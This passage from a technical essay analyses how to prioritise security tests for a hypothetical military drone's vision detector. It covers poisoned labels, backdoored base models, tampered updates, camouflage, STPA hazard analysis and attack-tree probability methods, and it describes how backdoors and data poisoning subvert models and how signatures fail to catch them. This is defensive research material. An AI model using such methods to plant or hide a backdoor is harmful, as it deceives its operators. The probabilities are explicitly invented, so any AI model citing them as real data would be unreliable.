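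The New Zealand National Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, joint guidance from agencies in eight countries, recommends all three but notes that signatures verify a file only against its source, so they don't reveal changes made before publication. If an intruder swaps the drone's model file on its way to the field, the signature no longer matches and the drone can refuse the file. But if the base model's publisher unknowingly trained it on poisoned images, the publisher will sign the backdoored model and the signature will be valid.

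Some formats let a model file carry code that runs when someone loads it. The joint guidance cites research from 2025 showing that such malicious files still reach popular sharing sites without being flagged. Storing only the model's parameters removes this danger, but it doesn't remove a backdoor, because the backdoor is in the parameters.

A bill of materials is mostly useful after a compromise is discovered. If a publisher announces that its model was compromised, the program can use the list to find which drones carry that model. The list cannot reveal a compromise that nobody has discovered, and if it includes only the subcontractor that labeled the data, it omits the labeling platform.

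Provenance records are more useful against dishonest labelers. An audit will find honest mistakes as well as any that labelers were bribed to make, and the record lets the auditor check whether the errors cluster on one vehicle type or a few accounts. But an intruder who controls the platform may also control the record, so the developer should keep a copy elsewhere. According to the joint guidance, full tracking of changes is still under development.

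It also suggests reproducible builds, in which the user assembles the model from its components and compares the result with the published one. This works for packaging software but is harder for training, because repeated runs can differ and the comparison may fail even when nobody has tampered with anything.

One sentence in the guidance seems relevant to likelihood, stating that joint reporting has "confirmed that adversarial actors are already poisoning AI training data." This is a good reason to keep poisoning on the list, but the guidance names no victim and gives no count there, so it doesn't provide a base rate.

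### What guidance and law require of suppliers

The joint guidance dates from 2025 and was expanded in March 2026. Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) summarizes the changes. The guidance tells organizations to identify their suppliers, including subcontractors, to quarantine and test outside data before use, and to write security duties and audit rights into contracts. Like the Department of Defense's tailoring guide, it lets each organization decide which measures to adopt.

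US law has gone further, at least in its written requirements. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 became law on December 18, 2025. Section 1512, which AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) reproduces, gave the Department of Defense 180 days, or until mid-June 2026, to adopt a machine learning security policy. The policy must cover threats including model tampering and supply chain attacks. A report to Congress on the department's existing practices and their gaps was due by August 31, 2026, but the section does not require the department to publish it.

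*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (AGORA, 2025) requires the department to develop a security framework for contractors that covers data poisoning, insider threats and tampering, and then to write the framework's requirements into procurement rules. It applies to entities that have a contract or other agreement with the department to develop, deploy, store or host the technology, which is a narrower group than the suppliers on the drone's supplier map. A labeling subcontractor's contract is with the developer, so the subcontractor must comply only if the rules or the developer pass the duty down, and the publisher of a free base model may have no contract with anyone.

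Congress wanted the framework to build on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a program for checking how contractors protect sensitive information. SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026) reported in August that the department had suspended the phase due to start on November 10, which would have required outside assessments for many contractors. Officials were still reviewing industry comments in September, according to Harper's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026). Where a supplier assesses itself, the map's last column should read "no". Even an outside certificate would cover how a firm protects information, and a firm can protect its files well while one of its labelers enters wrong labels.

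Two pending proposals would help fill in the map or the missing record of attacks:

- A rule that the department proposed in May 2026 would make contractors and subcontractors at any tier disclose foreign ownership if their contract exceeds $5 million, as National Law Review's *CUI, FOCI, Quantum, and CMMC* (2026) explains. Smaller labeling jobs would escape it, and so would most commercial products.
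- The House version of the 2027 authorization act would set up a program to report and analyze AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. The House passed it on July 22, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, but Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still listed the act as unfinished business on November 17.

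An incident program would be the most useful of these for ranking attacks because it could begin to supply the incident count that analysts lack, though it would take years to produce a base rate. A separate Senate bill, S. 5601, would require large AI contractors to report espionage, sabotage or manipulation affecting their models. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), the bill would cover contractors with at least $100 million in defense contracts if either the contractor or the company whose model it uses spends at least $1 billion on research. Most small labeling firms would fall below the contract threshold.

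### A different order of tests

Based on the supplier map, the base model is a stronger candidate for the drone team to test than the labeling subcontractor, its other main candidate. Nobody in the supply chain checks the base model for backdoors, its publisher may have no obligations to the government, and the work on detectors suggests that tampering with a model or its training succeeds more reliably than tampering with data.

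Tampering with a public base model may belong lower in this order, because the attacker may know nothing about the drone and the backdoor has to survive the developer's own training. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened one of their backdoors, though they did not test whether backdoors survive the full training that a finished language model receives. The eight-week test shows whether the backdoor survives training for the drone, which is another reason to run it early. If the backdoor disappears every time, the team can move the attack down the list.

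The team can run a shorter check on the labels in the meantime. Testing camouflage, the base model and the update takes 18 of its 20 weeks, which leaves two for an analyst from outside the subcontractor to examine 600 images away from the labeling platform. The analyst can also log in as an ordinary labeler and try to change a colleague's label after the vote. This check covers much less than the ten-week test and doesn't measure how many wrong labels the detector tolerates. It could also miss an attack that alters only the images, which others have used to make objects vanish, as Dunnett and colleagues note. Even so, if the labeling errors cluster on launchers, that finding is more useful than a success rate, and the labels go to the top of the list.

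The map also changes the update test. If the drone checks signatures, an enemy may find it easier to go through an employee at the developer who can sign a file without a second person's approval, so the four weeks of testing should include an attempt to get a bad model signed.

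## Analyzing accidents and attacks together

STRIDE and the supplier map list ways someone could deliberately harm the drone's mission. But a detector can also miss a missile launcher because of fog, which puts the soldiers on the road below in as much danger as if an attacker had hidden the launcher under a printed net. Safety engineers would normally study the accident, while security engineers would study the attack. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for studying both together, starting from the harm instead of the attacker.

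### What two separate reviews miss

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by the Pentagon's AI office, describes a hypothetical robot that passes two reviews. Penetration testers look for familiar software weaknesses, and a safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable. Neither group checks whether a printed patch or a false sensor signal could make the robot move dangerously. The same division of work exists in practice, where security specialists talk about threats and exploits while safety engineers talk about hazards and mishaps.

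The division goes back to the definition of a mishap. *MIL-STD-882E*, the US military's system safety standard, limits the term to events that result in unintentional death, injury or damage. A safety engineer who takes that literally can leave the net to someone else. Kapusta and colleagues removed the requirement that the harm be unintentional and counted damage to the mission as harm.

Joint analysis still has to keep fog and nets apart, because a remedy for one may not work for the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the detector's recall falls from 0.90 in clear air to 0.40 in fog, and that one flight in ten meets fog. If the drone searches a road on two days with unrelated weather, the chance that it misses an uncovered launcher both times is

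$$(0.9 \times 0.10 + 0.1 \times 0.60)^2 = 0.15^2 \approx 0.02$$

Now suppose a net also lowers recall to 0.40. The launcher's crew will hang it on both days, so the chance of two misses is at least $0.60^2 = 0.36$, even in clear air. A second flight prevents most of the misses caused by fog, but a much smaller share of those caused by the net.

Average recall also hides the net's effect. If netted launchers are one vehicle in a hundred, recall over all vehicles drops only from 0.90 to 0.895, so a safety engineer who monitors the average would probably see nothing wrong.

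### Following one missing command through STPA

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed STPA for accidents in which every part may have worked as designed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a Navy pilot who aimed at the aircraft in front, as planned, and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software substituted a better-placed missile, which was live. No part had broken, which is also true when a detector misses a truck covered with netting.

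Suppose that when the drone's detector finds a vehicle, it also commands the drone to circle so that the operator can take a closer look. This detail is invented, like the rest of the example. The analysis has four steps.

**Losses and hazards.** The people with a stake in the system first name the losses they want to prevent, which here are the death of soldiers and the failure of the reconnaissance mission. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. The drone's main hazard is that the commander treats a road as clear when a launcher is beside it. The launcher's presence is not the hazard, because the designers cannot control where the enemy places it.

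The analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who commands whom, with commands running down the page and feedback running up. The commander tasks the operator, the operator directs the drone, and the detector can send the flight computer a command to circle. The camera sends images to the detector, and reports go from there to the operator and the commander. A data-flow diagram would show many of the same parts, but not who has authority over the drone.

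**Unsafe control actions.** A command can be unsafe in four ways, and the analyst checks each one.

| What goes wrong | The order to circle |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives the command when it is needed | The detector gives no order while a launcher is in view |
| The command itself does harm | The drone circles a plywood decoy and runs short of fuel before it reaches the launcher |
| The command comes too early, too late or out of order | The order comes after the drone has passed behind a ridge |
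| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The drone leaves before the operator has looked |

The unsafe control action in the first row is "The detector does not order the drone to circle while a launcher is in the camera's view." Leveson and Thomas require the context to be the true state of the world, so the analyst must not add "because it misclassifies the launcher as a truck", which is a cause and belongs in the next step.

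The analyst then turns the unsafe action into a rule: the detector must order the drone to circle whenever a launcher is in view. Engineers can aim to build a brake controller that meets such a rule every time, but a detector with a recall of 0.90 breaks it one time in ten even without an attack. The developer therefore needs another rule elsewhere in the structure, for instance that commanders may not treat a road as clear just because the detector reported nothing.

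**Causal scenarios.** The analyst works backward from the missing order and asks what could explain it. The detector may have received bad images, it may have interpreted good images wrongly, or the order may have gone out without reaching the flight computer. (Strictly, an order that goes out and then gets lost is a separate type of scenario, but it leads to the same hazard.)

In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) extended the method to deliberate attacks under the name STPA-Sec. The analyst keeps the first three steps and adds the attacker in the fourth. In the handbook's example, a brake controller fails to brake after landing because it has no signal that the aircraft has touched down. The signal may be missing because the wheels are sliding on a wet runway and turning too slowly, or because an adversary has faked the wheel-speed signal. The drone's table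 has the same form.

| Where the problem arises | Without an attacker | With an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Images reaching the detector | Fog blurs the launcher | The crew hangs a printed net |
| What the detector learned | The training set has few launchers in snow | A labeler marks launchers as civilian trucks, or someone plants a backdoor in the base model |
| Time to process the images | An overheated processor drops frames | Fifty decoys overload the detector |
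| The order's route to the flight computer | A loose cable loses the order | An intruder blocks the order |

The net was missing from the first STRIDE table, but it appears in the first row here because an analyst who starts from a missed launcher soon asks what could be wrong with the picture.

Like STRIDE, the method works without a record of attacks, and the team doesn't need to know who the enemy is until the fourth step. Young and Leveson intended the method to shift attention away from the threat and toward the system structure that lets the threat cause a loss.

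### How the safety standard grades software

The military's safety engineers already had a similar problem with software. For most hazards, *MIL-STD-882E* has them combine a severity category with a probability level. The four severity categories run from "negligible" to "catastrophic", which covers any death or a loss of at least $10 million. The probability levels run from "frequent" to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. There is a further level for eliminated hazards. Engineers should use measured frequencies when available and verbal descriptions otherwise.

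The standard treats software differently. According to a passage quoted by LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, the assessment of software risk "cannot rely solely on the risk severity and probability" because the failure probability of a single software function is hard to determine. Leveson and Thomas explain that a failure probability assumes failures happen at random, as when a pump wears out, whereas a flawed program fails every time the triggering conditions occur. Its failure rate therefore depends on how often those conditions occur, which an enemy may be able to choose.

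The standard replaces probability with a software control category, which is based on how much authority the software has and whether anyone can intervene. Engineers look up the category and the severity in a grid to find a criticality index. Software with an index of 1 requires the most work.

| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: nobody can step in to prevent the mishap | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
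| 2. Semi-autonomous: an independent safeguard has time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant: something else must complete the command, and there are independent backups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential: the software informs a decision, but safety does not depend on the operator acting on it | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the program analyzes the requirements, architecture, design and code and runs in-depth safety tests, while at index 4 it only runs safety tests. If the program doesn't finish this work, the hazard receives a default risk level, high for index 1 and low for index 4. If it does, engineers use the results to reassess the risk. *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), from the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities (JS-SSA), gives guidance on the individual tasks.

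This is a military precedent for deciding where to test without first estimating how likely a failure is. Suppose nobody looks at the drone's images unless the detector orders the drone to circle. The detector is autonomous in this respect, and because a missed launcher can kill soldiers, its index is 1. If the developer adds independent sensors that also search the road, the detector might move to category 3 and index 2. The team can determine all this from the design, without guessing about the enemy.

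The precedent has limits for a team that tests attacks. The index applies to a software function, so every way of making the detector miss a launcher gets the same number. The team would also learn little from analyzing the code of a model whose behavior depends on its parameters, so it would have to put much of that effort into the training data and the base model. Under the definition of a mishap, an engineer could exclude the soldiers' deaths because the enemy meant to fire the missile. A test team that borrows the grid should count those deaths anyway, and it will need a separate scale for harm to the mission.

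The current text of the standard is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which is the 2012 edition (edition E) with a first set of changes, issued in September 2023 as part of a plan to reduce civilian harm. A larger revision may follow. In *MIL-STD-882E*, a Pentagon briefing named after the standard, DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. The Air Force would prepare an edition F if the group recommended a revision and a standards council approved. In May 2026, a safety supplement for one Air Force test organization, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (Department of the Air Force, 2026), still referred to edition E.

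### When a safety measure helps the attacker

*MIL-STD-882E* warns that measures optimized for one discipline may create hazards in others. Leveson and Thomas describe an example from the coast of Washington state. A rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When the cars were parked on a ferry, the crossing triggered the device. Nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

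That security measure caused trouble with no thief present. A safety measure can also give an attacker something to trigger. Suppose the drone flies home whenever it loses contact with its operator, which is sensible if the radio fails on one flight in a hundred. An enemy who learns of the rule can jam the radio over one road and move the launcher while the drone is away. The developer could let the drone finish its search without contact, but then nobody could stop it from straying into civilian airspace. Safety and security engineers would have to settle this together, because each group's remedy makes the other's problem worse.

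The signature check on updates has the same weakness. If the drone refuses to take off with a file that fails the check, an intruder who cannot forge a signature can still ground the fleet by corrupting files. If the drone instead falls back on its previous model, it can still fly, but the intruder can keep it on a model with a known flaw. The drone team should therefore include a corrupted file as well as a forged one in its four-week update test, and record what the drone does after rejecting each.

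Speed causes another conflict. Suppose an enemy finds a net pattern that defeats the detector, and the developer retrains the model against it in three days. The flight trials that showed the old model to be safe took six weeks, and they provide little evidence that the new one is safe. Kapusta and colleagues call for reassessment after major changes and name retraining as a common modification. If the program waits for new trials, the enemy has six more weeks with a net that works. If it doesn't wait, soldiers depend on a model that may have become worse at something else. A short set of repeat tests, agreed in advance by both groups of engineers, would make this choice less stark. It should cover the vehicles and weather conditions for which a new mistake would do the most harm.

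Under the safety standard's order of preference, designers should first try to remove a hazard, then reduce it through the design, and only then add protective devices, warnings or training. This order also helps against attacks, because a protective device that reacts to a signal can also react to a false one, while an attacker can't trigger a hazard that designers have removed.

### Evidence from accidents and from machine learning

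Leveson and Thomas report in their handbook that in every comparison with older methods, such as fault trees, STPA found all the causes that the older methods found and many more, often in software. Some comparisons used systems that had already had an accident the analysts didn't know about, and only STPA found the cause. Finding the cause of a real accident is better evidence than producing a long list of scenarios, many of which may never happen. But Leveson created STPA, the handbook gives no figures for these comparisons, and they concern safety analysis, not attacks on trained models.

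Work on applying STPA to machine learning has mostly adapted its steps. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) introduced DeepSTPA, which looks for failures across the stages of the machine-learning pipeline. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts the method to reinforcement learning, where the control rule comes from training instead of being written by a person, so the analyst has to reinterpret steps designed for ordinary components. This adaptation matters for autonomous weapons if such a rule steers the vehicle.

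*Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) compares five software tools that help analysts write causal scenarios. Two of them cover security as well as safety, one for the chemical industry and the other for aircraft systems. A weapons program would probably have to add its own scenarios for attacks on training data and models.

The hypothetical robot that passed both reviews illustrates a gap that joint analysis should close, but it can't show how often such gaps occur. A program could measure this on its own system by giving the same design to a safety group, a security group and a joint group with the same total hours, then counting the valid scenarios that only the joint group found.

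### Labor, analysts and ties

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labor-intensive, dependent on experts and too slow for rapid software development, and proposes language models as an aid. Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA takes much less time and money than traditional methods. Both may be right, because their handbook compares STPA with other formal hazard analyses, which a weapons program has to pay for anyway, while a software team on a fast schedule may do no such analysis. The drone team could limit the work by analyzing only the commands that can lead to soldiers' deaths.

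The result also depends on who does the analysis. Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action provably complete, but that guarantee doesn't cover the causes, and several of the handbook's lists of causes end in "etc." An analyst who doesn't know about backdoors will leave them out. The method does make omissions easier to spot. Every scenario traces back to a command, a hazard and a loss, so a reviewer can ask why one command has eight causes and another has one.

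The most serious objection to using STPA to choose tests is that it doesn't rank its scenarios. It is a worst-case method, and the analyst is not supposed to argue about which case is more likely. Leveson and Thomas reply that a team can rank the losses and give each scenario the rank of its loss. That separates the missing order to circle from some lesser fault, but it can't separate the causes in the table, because the net, the wrong labels and the backdoor all lead to the same missing order and the same deaths. The software criticality index also ranks them equally. To choose among them, the team needs some substitute for attack frequency, or test results that show which attacks work.

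One inexpensive test covers most of the table. During a simulated mission, the testers stage no attack but suppress the detector's order and its report by hand while a launcher is in view, then watch whether anyone finds the launcher by other means. If the operator or another sensor usually does, the team can lower the consequence score for causes that leave those other means intact. If nobody does, the developer has a problem to fix, even if the team hasn't yet settled whether the net, the labels or the base model is the most likely cause.

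## Attack trees and how their probabilities are calculated

The net, the wrong labels and the backdoor all lead to the same missed launcher, so the drone team still has to work out which attack would be easiest for an enemy. An attack tree breaks the enemy's goal into steps. Even without a base rate for a whole attack, the team can sometimes estimate the probability of a single step, such as getting a false file signed, and then combine the estimates by fixed rules.

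### Rules for combining steps

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) popularized the method with a diagram of how to open a safe. The root, at the top, is the goal. A thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly and come back later. Any one of these is enough, so they meet at an OR node. To overhear the combination, the thief has to both listen in and get the owner to say it aloud, so those two steps meet at an AND node. The leaves are the steps the analyst does not break down further.

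The analyst gives every leaf a value and works upward. The rule at each node depends on what the values measure.

| Value on the leaves | AND node | OR node |
|---|---|---|
| Possible or impossible | Possible if every step is | Possible if any option is |
| Cost | Add the costs | Take the cheapest option |
| Skill needed | Take the hardest step | Take the easiest option |
| Probability of success | Multiply | One minus the product of the complements |

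The complement of a probability is the chance that the step fails. For two steps with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$:

$$P(\text{AND}) = p_1 p_2 \qquad\qquad P(\text{OR}) = 1 - (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

Both formulas assume that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the other.

Under the cost rule, fixing one weakness may achieve less than expected. In one of Schneier's examples, which he stresses are only illustrations, the cheapest way into the safe without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. Paying that person more might raise the bribe to $80,000, but the cost of opening the safe would rise only to $60,000, because the thief would switch to threats.

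Schneier also warns that a tree is useful only alongside knowledge of the attackers. An intelligence service can afford steps that a burglar can't, so it may not take the cheapest path.

### A small tree for the drone

Suppose the root is "the drone fails to report a launcher in view". The team's four attacks are joined by an OR node, and each attack needs two steps joined by AND. All the probabilities are invented, and each is conditional on the enemy attempting the attack.

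| Attack | First step | Second step | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflage | Find a pattern that fools a similar detector: 0.30 | The printed pattern also fools the drone in flight: 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Wrong labels | Enter false labels: 0.07 | Defeat the second labeler's check: 0.07 | 0.0049 |
| Base model | Plant a backdoor in the published model: 0.05 | The backdoor survives the developer's training: 0.40 | 0.02 |
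| Update | Get an altered file signed: 0.02 | Deliver the file to the drone: 0.50 | 0.01 |

The OR rule gives the root a probability of

$$1 - (0.94 \times 0.9951 \times 0.98 \times 0.99) \approx 0.092$$

This is the chance that at least one attack works if the enemy attempts all four. If the enemy chooses only one, the best choice is camouflage, which has a 0.06 chance of working. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) treats these as separate measures, the total attack probability and the probability of the most likely attack. A team that reports "the probability at the root" should say which one it means, because adding attacks to the tree always raises the total probability but often leaves the probability of the most likely attack unchanged.

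### Where the leaf values could come from

In *Predicting Cyber Attack Probability using Probabilistic Attack Trees*, Bryant (2025) proposes taking the leaf probabilities from three sources, in order of preference: historical and design data, simple statistical models, and direct estimates by experts. Bryant works for a defense contractor, and the paper appeared in the ITEA Journal, a publication for test and evaluation specialists. Its example is a notional drone facing ordinary cyber attacks, with no machine learning involved. The tree estimates the probability that an attack succeeds if someone attempts it, and Bryant leaves the probability of an attempt to intelligence experts.

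Bryant uses historical data to calculate that the probability of any one person in the Department of Defense being an insider who takes information out is about one in a million. An earlier study had found 83 confirmed cases between 1985 and 2017, a period in which the department's military and civilian population fell from about 3.1 million to 2.1 million. The paper gives no period for the probability, but it matches the data only as a yearly rate, since 83 cases over 33 years is about 2.5 a year among roughly 2.6 million people.

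Bryant then assumes that nine out of ten spies are never caught, which raises the figure to one in 100,000. The leaves use this worst case. With 200 operators, the probability of an insider among them is 0.002, and with 50 people who have access to the encryption key, it is 0.0005. At the rate based only on caught spies, the leaves would be 0.0002 and 0.00005.

The larger problem is that the 83 cases show how often insiders were found, whether or not a foreign service had approached them. The tree requires the probability that an adversary who tries to recruit one of the 200 operators will succeed, which could be much higher. The cases also involve taking information, which is comparable to handing over a key but not to sabotaging a flight.

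Even so, this figure is the closest thing in the tree to a base rate. Bryant could calculate it only because the tree separates the insider from the rest of the attack. The drone team might use it as a rough starting point for the service members who install updates, but it fits labelers less well because they work for a subcontractor.

A leaf's probability can come from design data. Bryant's drone accepts only encrypted commands and flies home if it can't receive them, so the leaf for forcing the link into unencrypted mode gets a probability of 0.0. Bryant keeps the leaf in the tree so that testers will still consider it, but acknowledges that a small probability might be better in case someone finds a way around the design.

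Bryant surveyed cyber test experts to estimate the chance that an attacker who controls one component can successfully attack another. The survey varied three factors: the attacker's goal (five options), how robust the component is (three) and how mature the engineering process behind it is (three). It needed 45 questions, one for each combination, while an earlier version with more factors would have needed 720. A linear regression then finds the weight for each factor that best fits the answers, and these weights give a probability for any combination. Bryant cites research in which such models did better than the direct judgments of the experts who supplied the answers.

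The model gives an attacker who controls another device on the drone's internal data bus a 0.30 chance of successfully writing malicious data to an average component from a compliance-focused process. However, the paper's later example of multiplying at an AND node uses 0.01 for controlling a device and 0.45 for successfully sending a false navigation message, which gives 0.0045. The 0.45 seems to be for the same step as the 0.30. Using 0.30 would give 0.003, a third lower. The difference doesn't affect the method, but a reader can't tell which value produced the total at the root.

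Experts supplied the remaining six values directly. For example, they estimated a 7% chance that an adversary could take control of the ground station through a cyber attack over SIPR, the US military's secret-level network. Bryant argues that people can discuss and test "7%", whereas "medium" could mean almost anything.

### Elasticity and uncertainty

Bryant uses elasticity to find which leaves most affect the root's probability. In its usual form, elasticity is the percentage change in the root's probability divided by the percentage change in a leaf's. In the invented drone tree, raising the pattern's chance of working in flight by a tenth, from 0.20 to 0.22, raises the root's probability by about 6.3%, so the elasticity is about 0.63. Raising either label leaf by a tenth raises the root's probability by only about 0.5%. In Bryant's example, the measure points to hardening the ground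 station against attacks over SIPR.

Elasticity can't show the importance of a leaf set to zero. Raising zero by a tenth still gives zero, so the leaf for unencrypted commands has no elasticity, even if a design mistake would open the easiest path in the tree. Elasticity also doesn't measure how wrong a leaf's probability might be. Bryant therefore suggests using scarce test time on leaves with high probabilities or high uncertainty, to confirm or change their values.

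To record uncertainty, Bryant prefers to ask experts for a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value. Instead of 7%, an expert might say 1% to 15%. A Monte Carlo simulation then picks a random value from each leaf's range, calculates the root's probability, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain that probability is.

Multiplying the ends of the ranges would exaggerate the uncertainty. Two leaves at 1% to 15% under an AND node would give a range of 0.01% to 2.25%, but both leaves are unlikely to be at the same extreme. If one overconfident expert supplied both ranges, though, the two errors will probably go in the same direction, and a simulation that draws the two values separately will understate the root's uncertainty.

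Bryant leaves validating the method on real, complex systems to future work. He proposes recording many predictions before cyber tests and comparing them with the results. Checking small probabilities takes many attempts. Ten independent attempts will all fail 48% of the time if an attack has a 7% chance of success, and 90% of the time if it has a 1% chance, so ten failures do little to show which estimate is right. They would be strong evidence against a prediction of 30%, which would produce ten failures less than 3% of the time.

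The drone team can therefore learn more by testing single steps. Its eight-week backdoor test, for example, would help show whether the backdoor's chance of surviving training is near 0.40. Testing the whole base-model attack, which has a probability of 0.02, would take far more attempts and require someone to break into the publisher.

### One platform behind two leaves

The rules so far treat entering false labels and defeating the second labeler as independent, so if each has a probability of 0.07, the probability of both is 0.0049. But, as with the majority vote on labels, an intruder on the shared platform can do both. If that intruder is the only cause of either step, the two always happen together and the probability of both is 0.07, about 14 times higher.

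Wrong labels then go from the least likely attack in the tree to the most likely, ahead of camouflage at 0.06, and the root probability rises from 0.092 to about 0.152, even though no leaf value has changed. The elasticity of the labels also rises, from about 0.05 to 0.42, if the two leaves are treated as one event, which they now are.

Partial dependence also raises the chance that both steps succeed. If the platform accounts for three of the seven percentage points in each leaf and separate bribes account for the rest, that chance is about 0.032, more than six times the independent figure. At an OR node, a common cause lowers the probability instead. Two independent options at 0.07 give a 0.135 chance that at least one succeeds, but if one intrusion causes both, the chance is only 0.07.

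The simplest remedy is to ask a different question about the second step:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$$

The team asks how likely the enemy is to defeat the check, given that it has already entered false labels. Bryant's 0.30 is already conditional in this way, because it assumes that the attacker controls another device. The drone team's 0.40 is too, because it assumes that someone has already planted the backdoor.

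For larger trees, Kordy, Pouly and Schweitzer's *A Probabilistic Framework for Security Scenarios with Dependent Actions* calls the assumption that actions are independent "unrealistic for real-life situations". It joins the tree to a Bayesian network, a diagram with an arrow from each action to the actions it influences. Each action has a table showing how its probability depends on the outcomes of the actions that influence it. In the paper's example, an attacker tries to infect a computer, and the owner runs antivirus software with a probability of 0.9 if it is installed and 0 if it isn't.

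Ignoring dependence does not always change the answer by much. In their example, which uses probabilities they chose by intuition, the attack succeeds with a probability of about 0.29. Treating the actions as independent, with the same average probabilities, gives about 0.30. Assuming independence understates how often the antivirus software is both installed and running, which raises the estimate, but it also understates how often a delivered virus gets executed, which lowers the estimate by nearly as much. A team can't count on errors cancelling this way, and the label branch has no second error to offset the first.

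### Adding the defender

A plain attack tree shows only what the attacker does. *Attack–defense trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2014) added the defender's measures, which can appear at any level and can also be attacked. Its example is a data center that hires a guard to protect its locks. The guard carries keys to every room, so an intruder can bribe the guard, steal the keys, or overpower the guard with greater numbers and weapons. Cameras with remote surveillance then counter all three attacks.

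At a node with a countermeasure, the attack succeeds if the attacker's action works and the countermeasure fails. In the drone's update branch, the action is delivering an altered file, at 0.50, and the countermeasure is the signature check, which holds unless the enemy gets the file signed, at 0.02. The result is

$$0.50 \times (1 - 0.98) = 0.01$$

as before. The new form makes it clearer what the 0.02 depends on. If the developer adds a second signer, the team can draw that as a defense against bribing the first, and then ask whether one manager could order both to sign.

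### Borrowing scores from software flaws

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, March 2026) applies attack-defense trees to systems built on language models. Nagaraja and Bahsi wanted a method that works early in design, when too little is known about the network configuration to build an attack graph, which maps routes through it. Their case study is a healthcare assistant that reads patient records and uses outside tools. Each tree has one attacker goal, such as interfering with medical procedures, and each path divides into preconditions and the attack they make possible.

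For each leaf, they look for a comparable flaw in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities and reuse its exploitability score. The score comes from version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System and depends on how close the attacker must get, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether a user has to cooperate. If they find no matching flaw, they adapt the score of one with a similar entry point and preconditions, and record their reasons.

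Because these scores are not probabilities, they combine by different rules. An OR node takes the highest score and an AND node takes the lowest, on the reasoning that the hardest step determines how hard the path is. Extra steps of equal difficulty therefore do not lower the path's score. A path with five steps that each score 3.89, the highest possible value, also scores 3.89. By contrast, if each step had an independent 50% chance of working, the whole path would work only about 3% of the time.

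Nagaraja and Bahsi combine the highest exploitability with the impact they assign to each goal to get an overall score of 7.5, and 13 of the 15 branches in their three trees have exactly that score. They attribute this to their focus on network attacks that need no privileges and to the scoring system's coarse grades. They warn that equal scores don't mean equivalent risks, and they value the method more for comparing defenses. Protecting one of the five ways to reach the assistant's prompts lowered exploitability from 3.89 to 2.84, and protecting all five lowered it to 1.62. Adding human approval for high-impact actions didn't lower it further.

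Nagaraja and Bahsi see the last result as an advantage because it can stop an organization from paying twice for the same reduction. But the result comes from taking the lowest score. If a person would catch half of the remaining attacks, multiplying probabilities instead would show the risk falling by half. They still recommend human approval as a procedural safeguard, though a program based only on the scores would drop it.

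Borrowed scores are weakest when an attack uses no software flaw. For poisoning, the framework cites NVD's *CVE-2024-5185* (2024), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database for a flaw in a web application called EmbedAI. An attacker lures a user to a malicious page, which tricks the user into adding incorrect data to the application's language model. The score reflects how easily an attacker can get the data in. It doesn't depend on how many false examples the attacker adds or how much they harm the model.

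A bribed labeler already has permission to enter labels and needs no such flaw, so no software patch would stop the bribe, whereas repairing EmbedAI would stop the attack on that application. Camouflage fits the scoring even less well. The grades depend on whether the attacker works over a network, from nearby, on the machine itself or by physical contact with it, but a launcher's crew touches only its own vehicle. The nearest grade is probably "physical", which gives the lowest score, even though hanging a net is about the easiest thing in the tree for an army to do.

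Borrowing scores is more reasonable for steps that are software intrusions, such as breaking into the labeling platform or the update server. It still assumes that the drone's suppliers have an unrepaired flaw like the published one. The team could use borrowed scores as a rough guide to those steps and rely on its own tests for what happens to the model afterward.

### Shared steps and the cheapest path

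A team that trusts none of these numbers can still use the tree to find minimal attacks, which are sets of steps that succeed only if the enemy completes all of them. Suppose the team redraws the label branch in more detail. False labels enter if the enemy bribes a labeler or breaks into the platform, and the check fails if the enemy bribes the reviewer or breaks into the platform. The two minimal attacks are then to bribe both the labeler and the reviewer, or to break into the platform. A single break-in is enough because it causes both failures, which was hard to see when the branch contained only two boxes marked 0.07.

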